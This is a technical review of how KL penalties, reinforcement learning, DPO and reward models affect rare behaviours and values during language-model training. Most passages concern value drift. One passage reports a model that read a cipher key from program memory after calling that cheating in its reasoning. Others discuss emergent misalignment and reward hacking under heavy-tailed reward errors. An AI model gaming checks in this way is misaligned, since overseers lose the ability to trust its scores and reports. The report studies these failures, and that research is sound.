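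Those conditions, which include a convex set of available models, are demanding. The simplified dynamics that Sinha and colleagues analysed do not lead to the distribution closest to the original model. In the earlier example, two correct answers start at 60 and 30 per cent, and wrong answers make up the remaining 10. Once training has cut the wrong answers to 1 per cent, those dynamics put the correct ones at about 79 and 20 per cent, whereas the closest distribution would have them at 66 and 33. The model has moved only 0.04 nats further than it needed to, but the minority answer has lost a third of its original share. A small divergence is therefore weak evidence that minority views have survived.

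Lambert's lecture gives an example of how much the effects of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can differ. In a navigation task, researchers trained models on compass directions and tested them on "left" and "right". Accuracy on the "left" and "right" version rose from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent after reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3 per cent after SFT. Lambert also shows the log of a run of about a million episodes with no KL penalty (β = 0). The divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated without growing uncontrollably.

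None of these experiments measured moral or political opinions, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models. If it does, removing the penalty from the last stage of training would change a model's inherited dispositions less than one might expect. SFT, which comes earlier, would move the model further from the corpus.

### Which tokens change

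*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured the same closeness token by token. The team took solutions that RLVR-trained models had written for competition mathematics problems. At every position, they compared the trained model's next-token probabilities with those of the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL with a maximum of log 2.

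One model was trained with DAPO, a recipe that has no KL penalty, and its probabilities were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83 per cent of positions. For a model trained with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe, the figure was above 98 per cent. The penalty may not explain the difference, because DAPO also allows larger individual updates. When the team compared two DAPO models that differed only in that allowance, the one limited to smaller updates had fewer changed positions. SFT on the same base model changed far more positions than DAPO did.

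The gains from training depended on changes to a small fraction of tokens. The team recovered these gains by having the base model write a solution and replacing a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions eliminated the gains. At the positions that changed most, training mainly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model.

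This is reassuring about grammar and general knowledge, but a value can depend on very few tokens. Two models' 200-word answers about eating meat might differ only in that one has "acceptable" where the other has "wrong". The total divergence also need not be small when few positions change. If 2 per cent of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer contribute half a nat each, the total is 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for cheerful text.

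### Keeping narrow training narrow

The penalty's purpose is clearer when the training data come from outside the model. Researchers have found that SFT on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice, can cause emergent misalignment, where the model also misbehaves on unrelated subjects.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally otherwise. Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data didn't work, but adding a KL penalty that held the model to its original behaviour on non-medical prompts did. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the misbehaviour spread beyond medical advice again, so the penalty had preserved the model's other behaviour only while it was applied.

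Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared a KL penalty with other safeguards a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They tested harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, because a penalty that applies to every prompt hinders wanted changes along with unwanted ones. The best overall results came from mixing carefully chosen examples of ordinary instruction-following into the training data.

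Turner and colleagues avoided much of that problem by applying the penalty only outside medicine. This works when a developer knows which subjects the model should change on. It is harder to do for a general assistant, because its training covers every subject.

### The anchor as a limit on optimisation

There is also a safety argument for the penalty that doesn't depend on the corpus having good values. People wrote the corpus, so a reference model mostly produces things people ordinarily say and do. The penalty keeps the trained model close to human text, which may give optimisation fewer chances to find responses that score extremely well for reasons nobody foresaw.

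Taylor (2016) made this idea precise in *Quantilizers*. A quantiliser ranks the reference model's possible responses by reward, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their probabilities under the reference. No response can become more than 1/q times as probable as before. If harmful responses make up one in a million under the reference and q is 1 per cent, they make up at most one in 10,000 afterwards, no matter how much reward they receive. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q.

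The KL-regularised optimum gives the same kind of protection if rewards have a limited range. With rewards between 0 and 1, its ceiling of exp(1/β) matches the quantiliser's factor of 100 when β is about 0.22, and the ceiling rises quickly as β gets smaller.

A limit on the total divergence is a much weaker guarantee. Sampling from the top 1 per cent produces a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. With the same total divergence, a different change to the model could raise a one-in-a-million harm to 38 per cent of its responses. This is possible because KL divergence is an average, which can hide one enormous change among many small ones. Gao and colleagues make a related point, that a small but well-aimed change could transform a model's behaviour while keeping the KL divergence small.

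Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how badly the argument can fail when rewards have no upper limit. Suppose that the reward is the true value of a response plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. For example, let the chance of an error of at least s be 1/s². Errors of 10,000 or more then have a probability of one in 100 million under the reference model. A model that gives responses with such errors 1 per cent of the time gains at least 100 points of average reward from them, with a divergence of only 0.13 nats. If it instead gives responses with errors of at least a million 0.1 per cent of the time, it gains at least 1,000 points with a divergence of 0.02 nats.

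The reward can therefore grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, and no positive β prevents this. In the last case, at least 99.9 per cent of the responses are what the reference model would have produced, so the model is no more useful than before, despite its high score. Whether it is dangerous depends on the remaining responses. With a light-tailed error, where the chance of an error of at least s is exp(−s), the same gain of 100 points from 1 per cent of responses would require a divergence of about 100 nats, and a KL penalty would easily rule it out.

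Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Their result is therefore a warning about rewards developers may use in future, not evidence that ordinary RLHF has been failing this way. Capping the reward removes the unlimited version of the problem, but a cap that is large compared with β still allows training to multiply an output's probability by a very large factor.

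RLVR rewards usually have a cap, since an answer either passes the check or fails it, but a model may pass without doing the task. Ivison and colleagues found two clear attempts at this by their 9-billion-parameter model. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but instead read the key from the program's memory, after calling this approach cheating in its reasoning. Both attempts scored zero. Ivison and colleagues didn't run the same check on a model trained with a penalty, so they can't show whether a penalty would have helped.

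A more practical worry is that developers adopted the KL penalty to keep text coherent, varied and familiar to the reward model, not to preserve the values of the pretraining corpus. Modern models stay fluent without it, and a program that checks answers doesn't need familiar-looking text. When the original reasons no longer apply, the penalty seems only to reduce reward, and several developers have removed it. On-policy training may still keep their models close to where they started, but setting β to zero removes the guarantee that no response can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before.

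## Experiments on behaviours that are rare in pretraining

With little or no KL penalty, a consistent reward can make a rare behaviour common, but only if the model produces it at least occasionally during training. Several groups have tested how often the behaviour must occur, nearly all of them using mathematics or puzzles, where a program can check each answer and researchers can count how many attempts a model needs.

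These results are useful for studying the sampling problem, but they are weak evidence about much else to do with values. None of the experiments measured a moral or political opinion. A correct answer also earns full reward however unusual it is, whereas raters may dislike a rare value or disagree about it. The experiments can still show whether training spreads a behaviour that barely occurred beforehand, and whether it keeps rare behaviours that the reward doesn't depend on.

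### Pretraining with known exposure

Researchers rarely know how common a behaviour was in a model's pretraining corpus. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small, 100-million-parameter models entirely on synthetic arithmetic problems. Each problem began as a network of quantities linked by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A program turned the network into a story, so the same calculation could concern animals in zoos or teachers in schools. The number of operations, from 2 to 20, set the difficulty.

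The team pretrained models on 10 billion tokens each, with schools as the rare context: school problems made up 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of the data. These were all of the simplest kind, with two operations, while the zoo problems covered the full range of difficulty. Every model then received the same reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 200,000 problems of all difficulties, half about zoos and half about schools. In the tests, a solution counted as correct only if the answer and every intermediate step were right.

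When school problems made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not extend the model's arithmetic to them. At 1 per cent it did, even to school problems with 20 operations, though those in pretraining had at most two. Pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts, rose by up to 60 points.

The threshold in this experiment therefore lies between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and the KL penalty can hardly be the cause. Zhang and colleagues set β at 0.001, so a reward advantage of 0.014 points is enough to raise a one-in-a-million response to half of the model's output. Sampling is the more likely obstacle, because the models with the least exposure showed no rise in reward during training.

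The experiment doesn't justify applying the 1 per cent figure to real corpora, because it doesn't separate the effect of school problems' share of the corpus from that of their absolute amount. In this corpus, 0.1 per cent was about 10 million tokens, but in a 10-trillion-token corpus it would be 10 billion. The kind of exposure also mattered. In another test, school problems again made up 0.1 per cent of pretraining but covered every level of difficulty, and reinforcement learning then improved performance on them even when it used only zoo problems. By analogy, a rare moral view might be easier to extend if the corpus applies it to difficult cases as well as stating it, though experiments on arithmetic can't establish this.

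Transfer to school problems also required a minimum share of them in reinforcement learning. When pretraining contained 1 per cent simple school problems, almost nothing transferred if school problems made up 1 per cent or less of the reinforcement learning problems. When they made up 10 per cent, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points. Performance on zoo problems stayed steady even when reinforcement learning used only school problems.

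Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of moderately hard problems in pretraining, where problems had at most ten operations and the moderately hard ones were near that limit. Reinforcement learning always used problems with 11 to 14 operations. It helped most when moderately hard problems made up a fifth of the pretraining data, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. The reward barely improved when the model had seen very few moderately hard problems in pretraining, and a model that had seen many was already good at these problems and had less to gain. More exposure to hard problems still always led to better performance after reinforcement learning, so the mix with the largest gain did not produce the best final result.

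Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found a similar dependence with more ordinary text. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of web pages, encyclopaedia articles, mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning then improved its performance on competition mathematics only modestly. Adding 10 billion tokens, mostly of mathematics and reasoning, greatly increased the gain from reinforcement learning. Quadrupling the model's size without the extra text raised its performance before reinforcement learning but hardly changed the gain. The extra text also made the corpus a fifth larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text's subject matter.

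### Sharpening or discovery

Most studies start with an existing model whose exposure to the behaviour in pretraining is unknown, and compare its pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) before and after reinforcement learning. If training raises pass@k for one attempt but not for hundreds, it has probably made existing solutions more reliable without adding new ones, which researchers call sharpening.

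The best-known case for sharpening is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). As Qu (2026) summarises their result in *Primitives and Paths*, models trained with RLVR did much better on the first attempt, but their base models often caught up when given enough attempts. On this view, pretraining had already given the successful solutions some probability, and reinforcement learning increased it.

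Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time and reported that the trained model always succeeded on some tasks that the starting model never solved, however many samples they drew. They used a KL penalty, periodically reset the reference model, and modified GRPO in ways meant to keep the outputs varied.

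Wu and colleagues gave ProRL models and several others far more attempts at each question, mostly between 1,024 and 16,384. They define a model's empirical support as the set of questions it answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. Comparing these sets question by question shows losses that would not be visible in an average.

Of the 3,404 questions used to test the second version of ProRL, both the starting model and the trained one solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. The trained model alone solved 48, of which 39 were outside mathematics, and the starting model alone solved 175. For every model tested, the questions it no longer solved after training outnumbered those it newly solved. The difference was small for the two models with 14 billion parameters: each lost 23 questions, while one gained 8 and the other 16.

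Some of this turnover is chance, since two tests of the same model would disagree about some of the questions it rarely solves. But chance alone should produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, and 175 against 48 is far too uneven for that.

Lucky guesses are harder to rule out. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. With that many attempts per question, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems from 2024 and the first version of ProRL solved 25. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may cover only final answers. They also found that ProRL's final answers had become much less varied, with their average entropy falling from 1.30 to 0.66. Some of the lost solutions may therefore be guesses that the model has stopped making.

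Counting questions also understates the losses. A question stays in a model's empirical support as long as one correct solution remains, even if training has eliminated a dozen others. A model could pass this test on a moral question with many acceptable answers while giving only one of the views it gave before.

### Why the two sides disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how many attempts the models are given. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL answered 96 per cent of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both reached 100 per cent. A researcher who stopped after a few attempts might have concluded that training had created a new ability. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28 per cent to 4 on the first attempt, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 40 per cent and ProRL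 30. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried.

The word "support" causes further confusion because it has two senses. In the strict sense, it covers every possible response, so training could never discover anything. In the practical sense, it covers only the responses that appear in a given number of samples, so whether training has discovered something depends on that number. If training raises a behaviour that never appeared in 8,192 attempts to a rate of 10 per cent, it has only reweighted an existing possibility, but users will encounter something new. The practical sense seems more useful for values, because users usually see a single response and not the best of thousands.

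People also use "base model" for different things. ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been fine-tuned on a larger model's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues argue that such earlier fine-tuning makes reinforcement learning look like sharpening. They saved copies of their own model throughout pretraining and trained each copy in several ways. On grade-school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained copy raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first used SFT on worked solutions to the same problems, SFT raised pass@32 substantially and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it slightly. They suggest that the model had already seen good solutions during SFT, so reinforcement learning mostly refined them.

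Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 from about 2 to about 18 per cent. But some runs from the earliest checkpoints never improved, and these figures exclude them. When success is very rare, the outcome may depend on whether a run happens to produce a few good samples.

Bansal and colleagues drew at most 32 samples per question, which limits what they can conclude about rare solutions. Wu and colleagues applied DAPO, which has no KL penalty, directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and drew 256 samples per question. The trained model solved fewer questions than the original on four of six benchmarks, including Minerva, where the share fell from 63 to 55 per cent. Direct reinforcement learning can thus increase the number of questions a model solves within 32 attempts, yet leave it unable to solve some that the original could solve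 given hundreds.

Training length has a less consistent effect than the ProRL results suggest. Wu and colleagues followed a 300-step DAPO run on the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model that ProRL used. On olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained only 5 and lost 61. On two other benchmarks, gains briefly exceeded losses midway through training, but not at the end. The ProRL model was trained for much longer and still lost more than it gained. Losses occurred both with and without a KL penalty, so the penalty didn't cause all of them, and it didn't prevent them. Wu and colleagues compared complete recipes, so their results don't show which components were responsible.

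The choice of tasks may explain more than any of these. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with up to ten operations, then applied reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty. On the problems that pretraining had covered, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The model could already occasionally solve problems with 11 to 14 operations. Training on these raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on them and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had almost never solved. Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped little, because the model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

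This reconciles the two sides most convincingly, because the same algorithm sharpened what the model could already do in one range and extended its abilities in another. It also resembles the gradual route to the view about insects.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

A behaviour can be rare because the model lacks part of what the behaviour requires, or because it has all the parts but seldom combines them. Qu studied this difference using two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, wrapping around after 9, so 8 became 1. Each test problem required two to four operations in sequence, including at least one of each.

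Qu fine-tuned three small language models on different combinations of examples. Some versions learned both operations separately, while others learned only the first. Some also received 100 or 300 examples in which the operations appeared together. All versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. The table gives success on the first attempt before and after reinforcement learning. The figures for after reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

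| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| First operation, plus 100 combined examples | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| First operation, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2% | 0.1 → 23.4% | 0.5 → 39.9% |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| Both operations, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 4.6 → 31.1% |
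| Both operations, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 19.2 → 86.8% |

The two Qwen models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but reinforcement learning didn't teach them to combine the two operations. They had never produced a correct combination in the tests, so there was presumably little or nothing to reward during training. A hundred demonstrations were enough to change this.

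The Gemma model seems to be an exception, since it also scored zero on the 150 test problems, with 64 attempts at each, and still improved. But Qu found that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of those six only once, its overall success rate was about one in 21,000. A test on separate prompts can therefore miss behaviour that is common enough for training to reinforce. A developer who wants to know whether reinforcement learning might make an unwanted disposition more common should sample from the prompts that training will use.

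Qu proposes predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning from how often a model produces complete solutions and how well it performs the separate parts. The experiment supports measuring complete solutions much better than it supports measuring the parts. Some models that had learned only the first operation used the second correctly within complete solutions, but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. Qu acknowledges that measuring the parts hasn't yet predicted outcomes better than measuring complete solutions. Bansal and colleagues also found that a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally went with a higher pass@k afterwards.

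Something similar could happen with values. A model might express concern for insects when asked about ethics and plan a farm's work competently, yet never let the concern affect the plan. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only insect-friendly plans would then have nothing to reinforce, even though neither the concern nor the planning skill was rare. A small set of demonstrations might be enough for the learning to start, if the result for digit strings carries over to behaviour this complicated.

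Other comparisons suggest that demonstrations can teach behaviours that a model's own sampling misses. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and another with DAPO, on the same dataset. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41 per cent of questions on the first attempt and the SFT model 36 per cent. Within 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 67 per cent and the DAPO model 55 per cent. The SFT model solved at least as many questions as the original model on all six benchmarks. Bansal and colleagues found that SFT with an average of 23 worked solutions per problem beat direct reinforcement learning at 8 and 32 attempts, but SFT with one solution per problem did not.

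### A reference that has lost the behaviour

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the reference model. Cha and Cho (2025) come closer in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*. Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, and the small model tends to lose the larger one's rare behaviours. Developers often distil first and then train the small model on preferences, using the distilled model as the reference. Cha and Cho argue that this makes the lost behaviours very hard to recover, even with a strong preference for them, and that preference training should come before distillation.

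Their clearest test used clusters of points instead of language. They fitted a six-cluster model to a distribution of eight clusters, then distilled it into a model with three or four. The reward was highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. Samples from the three-cluster model fell in the region of maximum reward less than half as often as samples from the six-cluster model. Across 20 runs per setting, preference training before distillation generally produced higher rewards and more samples near the target than preference training afterwards, whether with PPO, GRPO or DPO. Training the distilled models for longer didn't fix this.

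They then repeated the comparison with SmolLM2 language models. The larger reference model had 360 million parameters and the distilled one had 135 million. The reward favoured text to which a third model assigned high probability. Again, preference training before distillation gave higher reward and closer agreement with the target, although under DPO the model distilled first covered slightly more of the original distribution.

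The second experiment is weak evidence about rare values. Cha and Cho made the target model by sampling from the larger reference at a low temperature, which favours its most probable text, so the rewarded behaviour wasn't rare. The two references also differed in size, and a larger model may be easier to train. A better test would compare two references of the same size, one with a particular behaviour and one that had lost it.

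The theory does support them when β is large. Their language-model experiments used a β of 0.7. At that setting, a one-in-a-million response needs a reward advantage of 9.7 points to make up half of the model's output. The highest possible reward under PPO was about 8.5, so even a perfect reward model could not have made such a response the usual one.

DPO's pull towards the preferred response starts at full strength however rare that response is under the reference, and weakens only as the model moves away from the reference. Cha and Cho therefore overstate the problem when they argue that DPO's updates vanish if the reference gives the preferred response almost no probability. If the preferred response starts out a million times less likely than its rival, then by the time the two are equally likely, the pull has fallen to about 1/8,000 of its initial strength when β is 0.7, and to about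 two-fifths when β is 0.1. A reference that has nearly lost a behaviour therefore slows the later part of that behaviour's recovery under DPO, and a smaller β removes most of this slowing.

Distillation may remove less than the argument implies. Cha and Cho sampled from the larger model at a temperature of 0.95 to make training text for the smaller one. For a choice between two tokens, this lowers a probability of one in a million to about one in two million, which would add only 0.7β to the reward needed to recover it. At a temperature of 0.8, the probability would fall to about one in 32 million. Distillation also removes more when a behaviour depends on many unlikely tokens, or when the small model lacks the capacity to represent it.

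## Experiments that track values through training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked language models the same 550 questions repeatedly during fine-tuning to find out when a model acquires its opinions. The questions came from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries, with 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. One question was whether to close the gates and stop immigration.

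At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the team averaged these estimates over each topic. These averages are what this report has been calling dispositions. GPT-4o's estimates may be biased, but two of the researchers checked 100 cases and found 92 per cent agreement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93 per cent of 25,000 answers.

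### Supervised fine-tuning moves stances first

The team started from four base models, two from the Llama 3 family (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). They applied SFT to each model using one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated.

SFT on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Nearly all of this rise happened in the first 9 per cent of training. The team saved its first checkpoint at about that point, so the change may have come even sooner. SFT on Alpaca raised the same model's share of neutral answers by only 1 point, but raised its share of answers supporting immigration by 15.

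The datasets themselves lean the same way. Among the WildChat conversations that touched on the 11 topics, 72 per cent were neutral, while 67 per cent of the Alpaca examples on those topics were supportive. This match is expected from SFT, although people use both datasets to teach instruction-following, not views on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues also examined 500 of WildChat's neutral conversations and found that 62 per cent were refusals to take a position and only 38 per cent were balanced discussions. They attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5. A KL penalty applied after SFT on WildChat would therefore hold the model close to GPT-3.5's habit of declining to answer, rather than to the opinions of the people who wrote the pretraining corpus.

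### Preference training on ordinary data

The team applied three kinds of preference training to these SFT models: PPO with a KL penalty, DPO and SimPO. Like DPO, SimPO trains on pairs of responses, but it has no reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model so that the preferred response scores higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

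Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on popular datasets causes "minimal to no value drift". Their figures for one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, support this less clearly. The table gives the change in each stance in percentage points.

| Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Opposes abortion | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| Supports immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
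| Opposes immigration | 0 | +10 | −1 |
| Supports climate action | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Opposes climate action | −1 | +10 | −3 |

"Minimal" fairly describes the abortion results but not those on climate action, where SimPO raised support by 27 points and PPO by 20. Both changes are larger than the 15-point rise in support for immigration that the paper presents as an effect of SFT on Alpaca.

SimPO, which has no reference model, moved support furthest on all three topics, as one would expect if a reference model holds values in place. But PPO has a reference model, as DPO does, and its result on climate action was much closer to SimPO's than to DPO's. DPO barely changed support for climate action, but it moved about a tenth of the answers from neutral to opposed. The methods also differ in other ways. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, PPO learns from the model's own samples,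 and SimPO adjusts for length. The paper gives no margins of error for these changes. A clean test would use one algorithm and vary only the weight on the reference model.

The researchers attribute the small changes to the preference data instead. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the other preference dataset they used, the preferred and rejected responses usually take much the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. If raters choose by style, the reward doesn't depend on stance, and the KL-regularised optimum keeps the reference model's odds between stances. The small changes are therefore weak evidence for the anchor, because the data would also give a method without a reference model little signal to change those stances. The shift on climate action may be a side effect, if raters liked confident or agreeable answers and such answers more often supported acting on climate change.

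### Preference pairs that disagree about values

To separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two responses to each prompt clearly disagreed. For each of 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one response supporting the relevant position and one opposing it. The supporting response was marked as preferred in every pair in one condition, and the opposing response was in the other.

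The next table shows how many percentage points each method moved the smaller Llama model, after SFT on WildChat, towards the stance the data favoured.

| Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Opposes abortion | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Supports immigration | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Opposes immigration | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Supports climate action | +5 | +44 | +24 |
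| Opposes climate action | +4 | +57 | +2 |
| Supports the death penalty | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| Opposes the death penalty | +14 | +81 | −1 |

DPO's results are the clearest evidence so far that preference training can make an uncommon value dominant. The model's opposition to abortion rose by 90 points, so it opposed abortion in at most 10% of its answers before DPO and at least 90% afterwards. The theory of DPO predicts this even with β at 0.1, because the labels were unanimous. A stance with a base rate of several per cent is still far more common than the view about insects, so the experiment doesn't show that DPO can make values that rare dominant.

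Bhatia and colleagues describe DPO as strengthening stances the model already favours and only partly reversing the others. This description fits their smaller Qwen model better than their Llama model. In the Qwen model, DPO raised support for immigration by 56 points but opposition by only 16, and support for climate action by 37 but opposition by 8. In the Llama model, DPO moved climate answers further towards opposition than towards support. The two models had the same SFT data and preference pairs, so some difference between the base models evidently persisted through SFT. That difference may be in values or only in how fast each network learns.

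The researchers attribute PPO's near-total lack of effect on values to the KL penalty, but the penalty can't be the whole explanation at the weight they report, β = 0.05. Their figures imply that the Llama model opposed abortion in between 3 and 10 per cent of its answers before preference training. Starting from 3 per cent, a reward advantage of 0.17 for responses opposing abortion would raise opposition to one half at the optimum. That advantage corresponds to 54 per cent of raters preferring the opposing response. In the data the opposing response won every comparison, yet PPO raised opposition by only 1 percentage point.

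Either the run stopped far short of its optimum or the reward model had barely learned which stance to prefer. Both are plausible, because PPO's learning rate was low and the paper describes training reward models for a single pass in batches of 128, which would be about 74 updates for this dataset.

The team also varied β, the weight on PPO's KL penalty, which comes closest to a direct test of the penalty's effect on values. On three topics, the Llama model's share of supporting answers stayed near its starting point with a large β and moved further with a smaller one. So the penalty restrains stances, at least in one small model with one SFT dataset, even if it doesn't explain all of PPO's stability.

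Whether values stayed stable under PPO also depended on the earlier SFT. In models that had gone through SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policy by 54 points and produced larger changes than DPO on 8 of the 11 topics in the opposing condition, according to the paper's appendix. These figures need checking because the appendix prints exactly the same changes, to two decimal places, for the Llama and Qwen models, so at least one set must be wrong. If either set is correct, PPO does not always preserve values.

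SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in its loss refers to where the model started, yet it did not change the Llama model's opposition to abortion. Bhatia and colleagues think that training has less effect once the preferred response leads by the required margin. But they also found that changing the margin made almost no difference, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. A simpler explanation is that SimPO, like PPO, used a twentieth of DPO's learning rate.

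The paper's test of β in DPO is harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues report that smaller values kept the model closer to the reference, but at DPO's optimum a smaller β lets the model move further away. Stopping training before the optimum might produce the reported pattern, because DPO's initial gradient on each pair is proportional to β. However, common optimisers largely cancel differences in the gradient's overall scale. Until someone repeats the test, it is weak evidence either way.

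### What reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model from a trained language model, so dispositions from that model's pretraining may affect how the reward model scores responses.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such dispositions in ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2 models. They had each reward model score a long list of words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead.

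They sorted the words with a dictionary from psychology that distinguishes agency, the pursuit of individual goals (such as "success", "ability" and "freedom"), from communion, which covers relationships (such as "love", "family" and "friends"). On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing in the world. The group averages differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

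Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The choice of base model could still change the top answer. One developer had trained reward models from both families on the same preference data, and the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

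The researchers found the same difference in word probabilities between Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so it existed before the models were trained on human preferences. They then used the idea behind DPO to treat the log-ratio between two models' probabilities as an implicit reward, weighting each word by how likely the models were to produce it. On this measure, the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings, which covered models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap was generally wider for larger models.

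These comparisons can't show that the corpora caused the difference, because Meta and Google also used different architectures, vocabularies and training methods. The comparison with the pretrained models does rule out the preference data as the source.

Christian and colleagues tested whether enough preference data would remove what a reward model inherits. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, both already instruction-tuned, with identical data and settings. On one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing while still far from closed.

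They repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. The gap between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared at around 100,000 comparisons. Many academic datasets are smaller than that. For example, the version of UltraFeedback that Bhatia and colleagues used has about 61,000.

Even 100,000 comparisons did not always close the gap between reward models built on different base models. The one built on Qwen 2.5 favoured communion more strongly than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the other two at the largest amount of data. On the 77,000-comparison dataset, its gap seemed if anything to widen. The team also examined a pair of reward models from other researchers, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a large gap between the Llama and Gemma versions. That pair was trained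 with a special loss that preserves the network's ability to generate text and may also preserve its leanings, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few with an ordinary loss.

The training experiments used one question with one-word answers, and the researchers compared how the reward models ranked words, not how large the rewards were. A large difference in rank might correspond to almost no difference in reward, while at a small β, even a slight difference in reward can matter a great deal. The researchers also didn't train a language model against these reward models, so the effect on a finished assistant is only inferred.

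### How the corpus can count twice

Christian and colleagues point out that correcting the KL penalty deals with only half of the problem, because the reward carries an inheritance of its own. The closed form shows how the two halves combine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reward model's score is

r(y) = h(y) + λ·log π_0(y),

where h is the reward that would reflect the raters' preferences exactly, π_0 is the base model's distribution, and λ measures how much of the base model's leaning remains in the score. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

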